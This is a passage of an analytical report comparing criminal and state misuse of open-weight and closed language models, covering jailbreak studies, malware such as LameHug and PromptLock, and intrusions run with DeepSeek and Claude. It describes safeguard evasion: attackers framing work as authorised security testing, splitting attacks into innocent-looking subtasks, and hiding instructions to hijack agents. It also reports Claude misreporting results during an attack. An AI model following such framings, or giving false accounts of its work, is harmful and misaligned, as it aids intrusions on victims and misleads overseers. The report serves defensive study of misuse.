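These cases support two readings of what open weights changed. The first is that providers could no longer cut an operator off. OpenAI could ban the surveillance tool's programmer but could not disable the tool. No company could withdraw Llama from Dougan, and the GRU's spending on servers suggests that he and his backers valued having their own model. Hartford could not withdraw Dolphin from the bot network either. He compared Dolphin to a lighter or a chainsaw and called deceptive political messaging an inevitable result of the technology, according to Raw Story's *'For good and for evil'*. However, the network's operator may have rented Dolphin from a host, which could still have cut off access.

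The second reading, that open weights merely made cheap operations cheaper and that these reached few people either way, overstates how much money open weights saved. Linvill and Warren thought the network probably cost little compared with the human troll farms of 2016 and 2020, but nearly all of that saving comes from replacing writers with a machine, which a closed model also does. If each of the 130,000 replies used 500 tokens, including the instructions and the post it answered, then at $2 per million tokens, which is more than the cheapest commercial models cost in 2024, the whole campaign would have cost $130. That is too little to give a political campaign a reason to change models.

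The first reading better explains why someone would choose an open model, but the second is correct that the propaganda had little visible effect. The provider's lack of control over the model also mattered less for propaganda than it might have, because the operators still needed platforms to reach an audience. X could delete the accounts, and Meta blocked most attempts by Doppelganger, another Russian network, to reach Americans in the last weeks before the 2024 election. These controls work only if platforms are willing to use them. *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs*, an article carried by the radio station AM 920 The Answer, argues that open models are more dangerous now that platforms have relaxed or abandoned moderation.

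Surveillance does not face this second barrier, because a tool that reads public posts and reports to an embassy needs no followers and no platform to carry its output. Low engagement is therefore not reassuring. The tool could do serious harm by correctly identifying one person who plans to attend a protest. Of the four cases, a provider's ability to see and stop the use would have mattered most in this one. Outsiders also know the least about what happened next in this case.

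## DeepSeek-R1 and open models inside cyberattacks, 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download, change and sell it. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, which helps most with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released a closed reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. R1's scores came close to o1's, and Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) at the security company HiddenLayer called R1's scores "frontier-level". No earlier open-weight reasoning model had come so close to the best closed ones.

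According to De Gregorio, R1 also answered more than 90% of questions correctly in a multiple-choice test of offensive hacking knowledge from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek's later V3.1 model scored 40% on Cybench, a set of practical hacking exercises, compared with 74% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

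The full R1 was far harder to self-host than the models hobbyists had been running on laptops. It has 671 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as the smallest LLaMA, and takes up almost 700 gigabytes. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's output. A laptop could run the smallest of these, but they were considerably weaker. Anyone without a data-centre server who wanted the full R1 had to use DeepSeek's app or rent access from another company. It therefore matters a great deal whether attackers who used DeepSeek ran the model themselves.

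### How easily the models gave in

Researchers began testing R1's safeguards within days. Cisco took 50 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public collection that covers cybercrime, misinformation and other subjects, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each. The program succeeded on all 50. It succeeded on 26% of requests with an early version of o1 and on 36% to 96% with the other models tested, according to SecurityWeek.

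The test used only 50 requests, so 96% means 48, and R1 differed from the weakest of its rivals by two requests. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the gap between R1 and o1, which complied with 13 of the 50, is much too large to be.

The figures also depend on the method. Enkrypt AI, another security company, got harmful content from R1 in only 45% of its tests in the same month, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). Cisco counted a request as a success if its program found any prompt that worked, and a program that keeps trying should succeed more often than a fixed list of prompts. Axios noted that American models can be jailbroken too.

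In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a broader comparison of R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1 with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, yet with a common jailbreak it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to read the press release with some care, but wording alone cannot explain a gap that large. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the evaluation compared models by country rather than by open or closed release.

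CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a job for its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away their users' login details. This is a serious flaw, but the victim is the person using the model. HiddenLayer's warning about R1 was likewise aimed at organisations considering adopting it. Much of the early alarm about R1's security concerned danger to its users, which is not evidence that criminals were using the model against others.

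Cisco published the most detailed comparison of open models in November 2025. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models. They also used another language model to converse with each one, starting with innocent questions and gradually moving towards forbidden content.

| Model | Harmful answers to single prompts | Harmful answers in conversations |
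|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma 3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, the models complied with 13% of the single prompts and in 64% of the conversations. The paper reports a two- to tenfold increase, though its own figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers warn that it may have counted some refusals as compliance and some compliance as refusal.

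DeepSeek's model was not unusually weak among those tested. Three others, two of them from Western developers, complied with harmful requests more often in conversation. Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's good result to Google's emphasis on safety, but the Gemma model they tested has only one billion parameters, and the others are many times larger. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation before it produces anything harmful.

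The study included no closed models, so it could not show whether open models are worse in this respect. Conley and Chang (2026) ran the same kind of paired test on closed models in *Proprietary Problems* and concluded that they too "collapse" when an attacker persists.

### Whom weak refusals help

All these tests measure how readily a model produces what its developer trained it to refuse. They involved no criminals or victims, and they do not show whether the harmful answers would have been useful. A model that agrees to write any malware but produces programs that crash will score worse on such a test than a competent model that usually refuses, even if a patient criminal would get more from the competent model.

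Weak refusals also make less difference to people who download a model, since they can use an uncensored copy, than to customers of a hosted service, who cannot alter the model. R1's weak refusals therefore mainly helped people who used it through somebody else's service, including the forum users who had grown tired of jailbreaks that stopped working. Because people can use uncensored copies of open-weight models, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested a later Chinese model, treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

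Even strong refusals depend on the model detecting that a request is harmful. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. In ten exercises with no stated malicious purpose, it never refused to develop attacks on software flaws. Real attackers don't need to tell a model their purpose, and in the first known attack by malware that queried a language model, the model's task would have looked like routine computer maintenance.

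### LameHug

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, discovered a phishing campaign against government bodies. The attackers sent the emails from a hijacked account and posed as a ministry representative. The attachment contained malware that CERT-UA named LameHug. According to CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), LameHug collected details of the infected computer, searched its common folders for documents and sent them to the attackers.

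The malware LameHug was unusual because it sent descriptions of some of its tasks, written in ordinary language, to a language model, which returned commands for the computer to run. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reported that the model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, and that LameHug reached it through Hugging Face's service.

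CERT-UA attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian hacking group that works for the GRU. It gave no reasons, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). The entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods, *LAMEHUG* (2026), repeats the attribution but omits the confidence level.

The attackers used an open model hosted by Hugging Face, which received every request and could have blocked the senders, leaving all the copies of LameHug without commands. A state agency could afford a server powerful enough for a model of this size, so the use of a public service suggests that the GRU was either experimenting or cared more about convenience than about being cut off. Traffic to a well-known website may also attract less suspicion than traffic to an unknown server. Open weights contributed indirectly, since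 Hugging Face could offer the model only because Alibaba had published it. But a closed model would probably have worked just as well, because hardly any provider would refuse to explain how to list the files on a computer.

The model seems to have added very little to the attack. According to the CERT-UA alert quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the descriptions were fixed in advance, so the attackers knew exactly what they wanted the program to do. Anyone able to build the rest of LameHug could have looked up the commands in a few minutes. The most likely advantage is in avoiding detection, because antivirus software has less to recognise if the commands are not stored in the program and their wording can change between runs. But using the model also made the malware depend on an outside company and an internet connection.

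LameHug is still important because it shows that somebody used an open-weight model in a live attack on a government. It is weaker evidence of harm, since CERT-UA did not report how many computers the program infected or whether the attackers obtained anything valuable.

### PromptLock

On 26 August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier, to write scripts that would search through files and then copy or encrypt them. ESET had found versions for Windows and Linux on the scanning site VirusTotal. According to Infosecurity Magazine, ESET emphasised that it had not seen PromptLock in any real attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

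This caution was justified. The next week, academics contacted ESET, and the program turned out to be their research at New York University, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025).

In the meantime, The Hacker News (2025) had described PromptLock as another sign that AI was making things easier for cybercriminals, even those without technical expertise. But PromptLock was written by university researchers, who had that expertise, and neither writing it nor uploading it to VirusTotal involved a crime. A file on VirusTotal shows that somebody wrote a program and somebody uploaded it, but not that either was a criminal.

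PromptLock's design, though, makes much fuller use of open weights than LameHug does. The model was too large to install on a victim's machine, so the malware would get its scripts from a server the attacker controlled. No company would see the requests or be able to stop them. Defenders could still block the connection, and police could seize the server, as they can with other remotely controlled malware.

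In Cisco's tests, gpt-oss-20b was one of the two models that gave in least often to single prompts, at 6%. It still wrote the components of ransomware, presumably because each one looks harmless by itself. Backup software also searches for files, copies them and encrypts them.

PromptLock's scripts could differ on each run, which ESET thought could make such malware significantly harder to detect if properly implemented. Its encryption used an existing published cipher. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* argues that local models could lower the technical barrier for attackers, but criminals without much skill could already rent finished ransomware from others. The university's program would not have helped them break into a company's network or collect the ransom.

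### Break-ins with hosted DeepSeek models

The best evidence of models contributing to successful intrusions comes from 2026. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGates are firewalls made by the American company Fortinet, and organisations often use them to let staff connect from outside. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attacker found devices whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly used passwords, without needing to exploit any flaw in the devices. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) reported Amazon's view that the attacker was a small group or possibly one person.

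Amazon found that the attacker had used at least two commercial AI providers but did not name them. An independent researcher separately identified DeepSeek and Claude. Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* reported that the attacker had left a server open with 1,402 files, including stolen firewall settings, folders labelled "claude" and logs of DeepSeek use. CyberInsider described a program on the server that sent information about victims' networks to the two models and got back attack plans and lists of priorities. A settings file also gave Claude's coding agent advance permission to run several hacking tools.

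The attacker took the complete database of staff passwords from several organisations. Amazon also saw attempts on backup servers, which often precede ransomware, but did not report any ransomware. Yet the attacker could not adapt when a plan went wrong or repair a broken attack program, and usually gave up on systems with up-to-date software. Someone with so little skill is unlikely to have written the large collection of custom tools on the server without the models' help. AWS judged that work on this scale would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team.

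That judgment is plausible for the tools and the planning, but less convincing for the break-ins, because criminals were guessing passwords automatically long before language models existed. CyberInsider mentions 2,516 targets in 106 countries, but these were systems that the attacker's software had processed, not confirmed victims.

Little of this help can be credited to open weights. Claude is closed, and Amazon describes both providers as commercial services, so the attacker apparently reached DeepSeek over the internet like any other customer. Even if DeepSeek had never released its weights, the attacker could still have bought access to its models. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek was essential, because Amazon says the attacker used one service mainly for planning and building tools and the other for extra help with difficulties inside a victim's network, but does not say which was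 which.

Later in 2026, Unit 42 described a clearer case of DeepSeek use. A Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai had connected a DeepSeek model to an agent program that could search for targets and attack them without supervision. The evidence again came from an exposed server, this time because the agent had shared the hacker's whole home directory on the internet while carrying out an order. The settings showed that the requests went directly to DeepSeek's own service.

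DeepSeek's model chose its own targets and downloaded attack programs that other people had published, but it did not break into anything. In one session it examined about 40 systems and found three with vulnerable software, but could not break in because the pages it needed required a login. The hacker using the model also took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers in campaigns that Unit 42 classifies as manual.

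Unit 42 nevertheless concluded that autonomous attacks are "operationally viable" and that the margin of failure was narrow. The second point is fair, since a less careful owner might have left those pages open. But the company also wrote that the system had done hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. Much of that work was looking up systems in a search engine for internet-connected devices and checking the software version of a few dozen of them, which an ordinary script can also do in minutes.

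The hacker had tried closed models too. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that the hacker settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option, which is probably right about the autonomous agent. But a closed model may have had some part in the attacks that worked. The hacker had given OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, access to the folders where the attack programs were developed, and Unit 42 noted that these folders matched the successful campaigns. No chat logs survived to confirm or rule this out.

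A third investigation found a more capable group using DeepSeek. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io discovered 2,431 files on a server in Hong Kong, and Paganini (2026) summarised their contents in *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*. The attackers had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and into two Taiwanese companies. They took the names, national identity numbers and job titles of Thai government employees. The models had revised attack programs after failed attempts and built fake login pages for stealing passwords.

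Claude itself may not have been involved in this campaign, although it was described as a joint effort by Claude Code and DeepSeek. Claude Code is Anthropic's program for letting a model carry out tasks on a computer, and users can set it to work with other companies' models. Hunt.io called DeepSeek-v4-pro the "underlying reasoning model", which suggests that it was running inside Claude Code in place of Claude. If so, the campaign differed in an important way from the Chinese operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude did much of the work and Anthropic could see it. Paganini does not say who hosted DeepSeek-v4-pro, so this may have been a self-hosted model or another case of hosted use.

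Unlike most evidence about misuse, these three discoveries came from the attackers' own servers rather than a provider's logs, so they had a fair chance of revealing a self-hosted model. The attackers used hosted services in two of the cases, and how they accessed the model in the third is unknown. Three careless groups are a very small sample, though, and hackers who take the trouble to self-host a model may also be more careful about locking their servers.

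Download and query figures do not show how common self-hosting is among attackers either, because they do not distinguish attackers from other users. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Hosted use was also heavy. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies running the models.

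The companies providing the models missed the most obvious chance to stop the FortiGate attacker and the hacker in Zhuhai. DeepSeek could have closed the Zhuhai hacker's account, as OpenAI did, but Unit 42 doesn't mention it doing so. A ban might not have stopped the hacker for long, because DeepSeek published its weights and the hacker could have moved to another company hosting the model. Open release may therefore have made these attackers harder to stop, even though they never downloaded a model.

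## Misuse of closed models in the same years

Criminals and state hackers also used closed models throughout this period, and far more of that misuse has become public. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. All three choose which cases to publish and have an interest in looking vigilant.

### Five state-linked groups

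In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the accounts of five government-linked hacking groups. Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 state and criminal groups. It spotted these five by watching infrastructure they were known to use, and passed its findings to OpenAI. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes what each group wanted from the models.

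| Group | Country | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (APT28) | Russia | Researching satellite communications and radar imaging, simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea, drafting likely phishing emails, reading about known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Writing phishing emails, including one aimed at prominent feminists; learning to disable antivirus software |
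| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Writing scripts, translating, researching hacking tools |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Looking up intelligence agencies and notable people, translating technical papers, fixing code |

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had found a significant attack that relied on the models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 added little to what hackers could already do with public tools. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it fits the requests, many of which a search engine could have answered. The detection method was narrower than the announcement might suggest, and it would probably have missed a group that worked from new servers or that Microsoft had never heard of.

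CERT-UA tentatively linked APT28 to the LameHug malware, which used an open Qwen model 17 months after the group lost its OpenAI accounts. Nobody has shown why LameHug's makers chose Qwen, so it is not known whether losing those accounts pushed the group towards open weights.

### Influence operations and scams

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covers five propaganda campaigns that the company had cut off by May of that year. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial company in Israel. Their staff used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles in several languages and to debug code. Some also generated replies to their own posts to make them look popular. None scored above two on the Breakout Scale, meaning that they posted on several platforms without reaching genuine communities.

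CopyCop scored higher mostly because of its forged videos and friendly influencers, not its Llama-generated articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that distribution also mattered more than the text in a Russian campaign that used ChatGPT. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the posting account seemed to explain the difference.

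The same report describes a romance scam very likely run from Cambodia. Paid advertisements for a fake dating agency led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where scam workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages urging them to pay for a series of "missions". A few users identified themselves as scam workers, including one who gave his occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Their records suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. In one example, OpenAI seems to have misplaced a decimal point, converting a demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000 instead of about $1,200.

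This is close to what Schneier and Raghavan predicted in 2023, except that the scammers paid for a closed model instead of running LLaMA on laptops, and still employed people to do much of the talking.

By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks that misused its models. Its latest hacking cases included Russian-speaking malware developers who, after ChatGPT refused their direct requests, asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and presumably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the hackers in any of these cases a new ability. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, though this estimate includes only the scammers OpenAI has detected.

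### Claude as the attacker's hands

Anthropic's cases from 2025 are much more serious. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker used Claude Code to scan thousands of remote-access systems, collect passwords and copy files. Claude then analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in bitcoin.

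The criminal got past Claude's safeguards with a standing instruction file that presented the work as authorised security testing. The file also contained detailed attack methods, so the criminal was probably not a beginner. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and gave technical details to other companies. Anthropic does not say whether any victim paid, but the theft of medical records and social security numbers is still harm. The logs connect that harm to Claude much more directly than anything in the record connects harm to self-hosted models.

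In a longer case from the same report, a Chinese attacker used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. The attacker used Claude mainly for advice and programming.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers had built a system that divided each attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and passed them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company and were testing defences.

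Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The percentage measures effort and doesn't reflect the importance of human decisions, such as which targets to attack and which data to take. People also had to check all of Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or claimed to have discovered information that was already public. The hacking tools were mostly standard open-source ones.

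Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The group seems to have given other teams its access to some victims' networks before the bans. The published report names no victims and includes no technical traces of the attack that an outsider could check.

### Stolen access

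Some people misuse closed models through somebody else's API key rather than an account in their own name. An API key is a password-like code that lets a program send requests to a model, and the provider bills the key's owner for those requests.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, which collected keys that Azure customers had accidentally exposed online. Some members wrote software to get around the safeguards, and others adapted it and sold access, often at several price levels. Buyers used it mainly to make sexual images of celebrities and others, so the case concerns image generation more than text.

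Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website the operation depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to its amended complaint, the Iranian defendant controlled stolen keys and the code for a tool called de3u. After the seizure, suspected members of the group wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. The lawyers also received a message alleging that a single service had more than 3,500 users. That accusation is poor evidence of scale, and Microsoft gives no figure for how many customers lost access or found another seller.

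The trade later became useful to hackers too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. A stolen key therefore gives an attacker some of the anonymity of a self-hosted model without the cost of the computing. But the provider can still read the prompts, and can cancel the key once somebody notices.

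### Why the worst known cases involved closed models

The most serious documented intrusions of 2025 all involved Claude. Attackers may have preferred closed models because those models were better at hacking, or because they required no expensive hardware and Claude Code could already run commands. Or attackers may have used open models just as much, and the public may have heard about Claude because only a closed provider could see the abuse and chose to publish it.

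The three published cases provide little evidence for choosing between these explanations. All three reports came from Anthropic, which sees only what people do with Claude, so they would have involved a closed model however many attackers preferred DeepSeek. Even if every intrusion had been equally likely to become public and serious attackers had split evenly between open and closed models, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that all three cases involved closed models.

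In the three cases described earlier, investigators found attackers' own unprotected servers in 2026. All three cases involved DeepSeek's models and showed some sign of a closed model or a closed company's software. This suggests that provider reports miss a good deal of open-model use, but it cannot settle the question for 2025, because open models had improved by 2026.

The trade in stolen access is better evidence that some criminals really do prefer closed models, because they work hard to steal access to them even though open weights are free. In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude, all of which failed. That person evidently wanted the model's capability. People who buy stolen access may just want cheap computing, or may be ordinary customers looking for a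 discount. One group exploited this demand by advertising cheap Claude access, then secretly sending customers' requests to a different model and stealing their login details.

Several kinds of evidence would help separate the explanations:

- Researchers could run the November attackers' method on identical test networks, once with the Claude model of that time and once with the best open model then available. If the open model got as far, capability would not explain the pattern.
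- Companies that host open models could publish abuse reports like OpenAI's. If attackers often rented open models but rarely ran their own, convenience probably mattered a great deal.
- Police could record which models they find on computers seized from hackers. If those were mostly closed, the pattern would not be just a product of who publishes.

For now, differences in visibility are enough to explain the pattern in the published cases. Capability probably also mattered in 2025, because forum users who tried self-hosted models found them much weaker than closed ones, and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved far fewer practical hacking exercises than GPT-5.

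### Do closed models refuse more?

A pilot test from July 2026 suggests that the difference between open and closed models is more complicated than open models refusing much less often, which would have given attackers a strong reason to choose them. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, asked four closed and 23 open models for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Around a third gave real assistance towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would provide.

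The test used single questions, with no jailbreaks or second attempts, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42% when the supposed user claimed to be a researcher asking for the same thing. In 15% of responses, the model warned about the danger and then answered anyway.

Among models with their safeguards intact, being closed or open did not separate those with good results from those with bad ones. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax came close. However, four closed models are too few to compare the two groups confidently.

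The pilot also included two open models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two models do not account for the poor overall result. Without them, at least 28% of responses would still have given real assistance, assuming every model received about the same number of prompts.

Like the tests of DeepSeek's safeguards, the pilot measures models' answers rather than real attacks. Tech Against Terrorism tracks real plots separately. The pilot suggests that an attacker gains little by switching from a closed model to an open one when both have their safeguards intact, but gains a lot by using a model whose safeguards have been removed. Only open weights let an attacker remove them permanently.

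### What the bans achieved

In October 2024, Anthropic's automated checks blocked two of four accounts that North Korean hackers had just created, and the hackers abandoned the other two. They had not sent a prompt from any of the four, and no other ban in these reports came so early in a user's activity. The hackers were part of a campaign that uses fake job interviews to infect software developers' computers. The ban kept them from using Claude, but the campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

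Anthropic also says it shut down a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before the network could build an audience. By then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles. Most such propaganda never finds genuine readers, so it is hard to credit the ban with the network's lack of an audience. In the extortion and espionage cases, the bans came after the break-ins, and the attacker in Vietnam had been active for nine months before staff found the activity while looking for threats.

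Some banned users returned to the same service or moved to another. Stop News, a Russian propaganda operation, returned to ChatGPT and had it write prompts that appeared to be for other companies' video models. The people behind another operation, A2Z, lost their OpenAI accounts in 2024 and later used Claude. OpenAI could make that connection only because Anthropic had published its own findings. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they leave out most moves to open-weight models, with rare exceptions such as the bot network that seems to have switched to Dolphin.

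A model's refusal does not always prevent misuse. A user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also mentioned that the organisation ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines. But OpenAI said the operation had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so it could probably have run the campaign without any model.

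Bans seem to matter most against people with few alternatives, such as the forum beginners who complained about jailbreaks that stopped working, because a well-funded group can replace its accounts or change models. Measuring the effect properly would require knowing how many banned users return, how quickly, and whether they do less damage afterwards, but the reports don't include this information.

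Monitoring lets the provider of a closed model warn victims even if the abusers do not give up. In the November case, Anthropic could see which organisations the attackers had targeted, and it warned those affected. If the group had run an open model on its own server, the victims would have had to find the intruders themselves.

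## Whether fraud, cybercrime and terrorism figures rose

Most of the cases described so far are public because a provider, a researcher or a careless attacker revealed them. Crime statistics depend less on such disclosures, since people who lose money can report the loss without knowing whether the criminal used a model, or which one. But without that information, nobody can tell from a national total alone whether it rose because of open-weight models, closed models, cryptocurrency or a better-known complaints website.

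Reported losses rose sharply. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the public online. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses at $20.9 billion for 2025, five times the 2020 figure of $4.2 billion. The 2019 total was $3.5 billion.

The number of complaints jumped from about 467,000 in 2019 to 792,000 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic and two years before ChatGPT. It then grew slowly to 859,532 in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, and passed a million in 2025. Most of the growth in total losses since 2020 therefore came from the increase in money lost per complaint, from about $5,300 to $20,700.

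If language models mainly let criminals contact more people, the number of complaints should probably have grown faster than that. But a chatbot that keeps a victim talking for weeks could raise the average loss instead. A shift towards investment scams could also raise it, because they cost the average complainant about $118,000 in 2025, compared with about $1,100 for phishing.

IC3's figures have well-known defects, since reporting is voluntary, some people file twice, and many victims never file. FBI analysts also adjust the reported losses and give each complaint a single crime type, which they may later change. These problems matter little for a rough comparison between years if victims' and analysts' habits stayed the same, but nobody can be sure that they did.

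### Projecting the losses to 2025

An obvious test is whether later losses exceeded the trend from before LLaMA leaked in March 2023. Losses were $3.5 billion in 2019, $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022.

If losses grow by a constant percentage each year, their logarithm follows a straight line, and the line that best fits the four totals gives growth of 45% a year. Losses in billions of dollars are then roughly *L* = 3.25 × 1.45^*t*, where *t* is the number of years since 2019. If losses instead grow by a constant amount each year, the best fit is *L* = 2.76 + 2.31*t*, or an extra $2.3 billion a year.

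| Year | Reported losses ($bn) | Projection with constant percentage growth ($bn) | Projection with constant dollar growth ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| 2024 | 16.6 | 21.0 | 14.3 |
| 2025 | 20.9 | 30.5 | 16.6 |

Reported losses in 2025 were $9.6 billion below the percentage projection and $4.3 billion above the straight-line projection. If the first gap were an effect of releasing LLaMA and its successors, the releases would have cut crime by a third. The percentage projection fits the four early totals somewhat better, but growth of 45% a year cannot continue for long, because reported losses would exceed the whole US economy within about 20 years. The percentage projection also depends on the starting year, and leaving out 2019 raises its 2025 figure to about $40 billion.

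Even a perfect projection would not solve the problem, because the gap would include the effects of everything that changed after 2022. ChatGPT came out three months before the leak, and criminals could use both closed and open models throughout the period. Cryptocurrency also became much more important, and complaints mentioning it accounted for $11.4 billion, or 54%, of losses in 2025. The largest source was cryptocurrency investment fraud, at $7.2 billion, which the FBI attributes mostly to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. Cryptocurrency does not explain the whole increase, though. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* reports that cryptocurrency-related losses rose by 22% in 2025, which implies that all other losses rose by about 30%.

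The absence of a gap would not have ruled out harm from open models, because defences also changed. The FBI says one of its operations against cryptocurrency scams has prevented more than $500 million in potential losses since 2024. Extra fraud committed with a language model could have offset a reduction in losses like that, leaving the total unchanged.

The series is also too erratic to show anything but a very large effect. Annual growth in losses ranged from 20% to 64% between 2019 and 2025. Open models could have caused a billion dollars of fraud in 2025 without a noticeable effect on the total, since that is only 5% of the year's losses.

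### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI also labeled 22,364 complaints in 2025 as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

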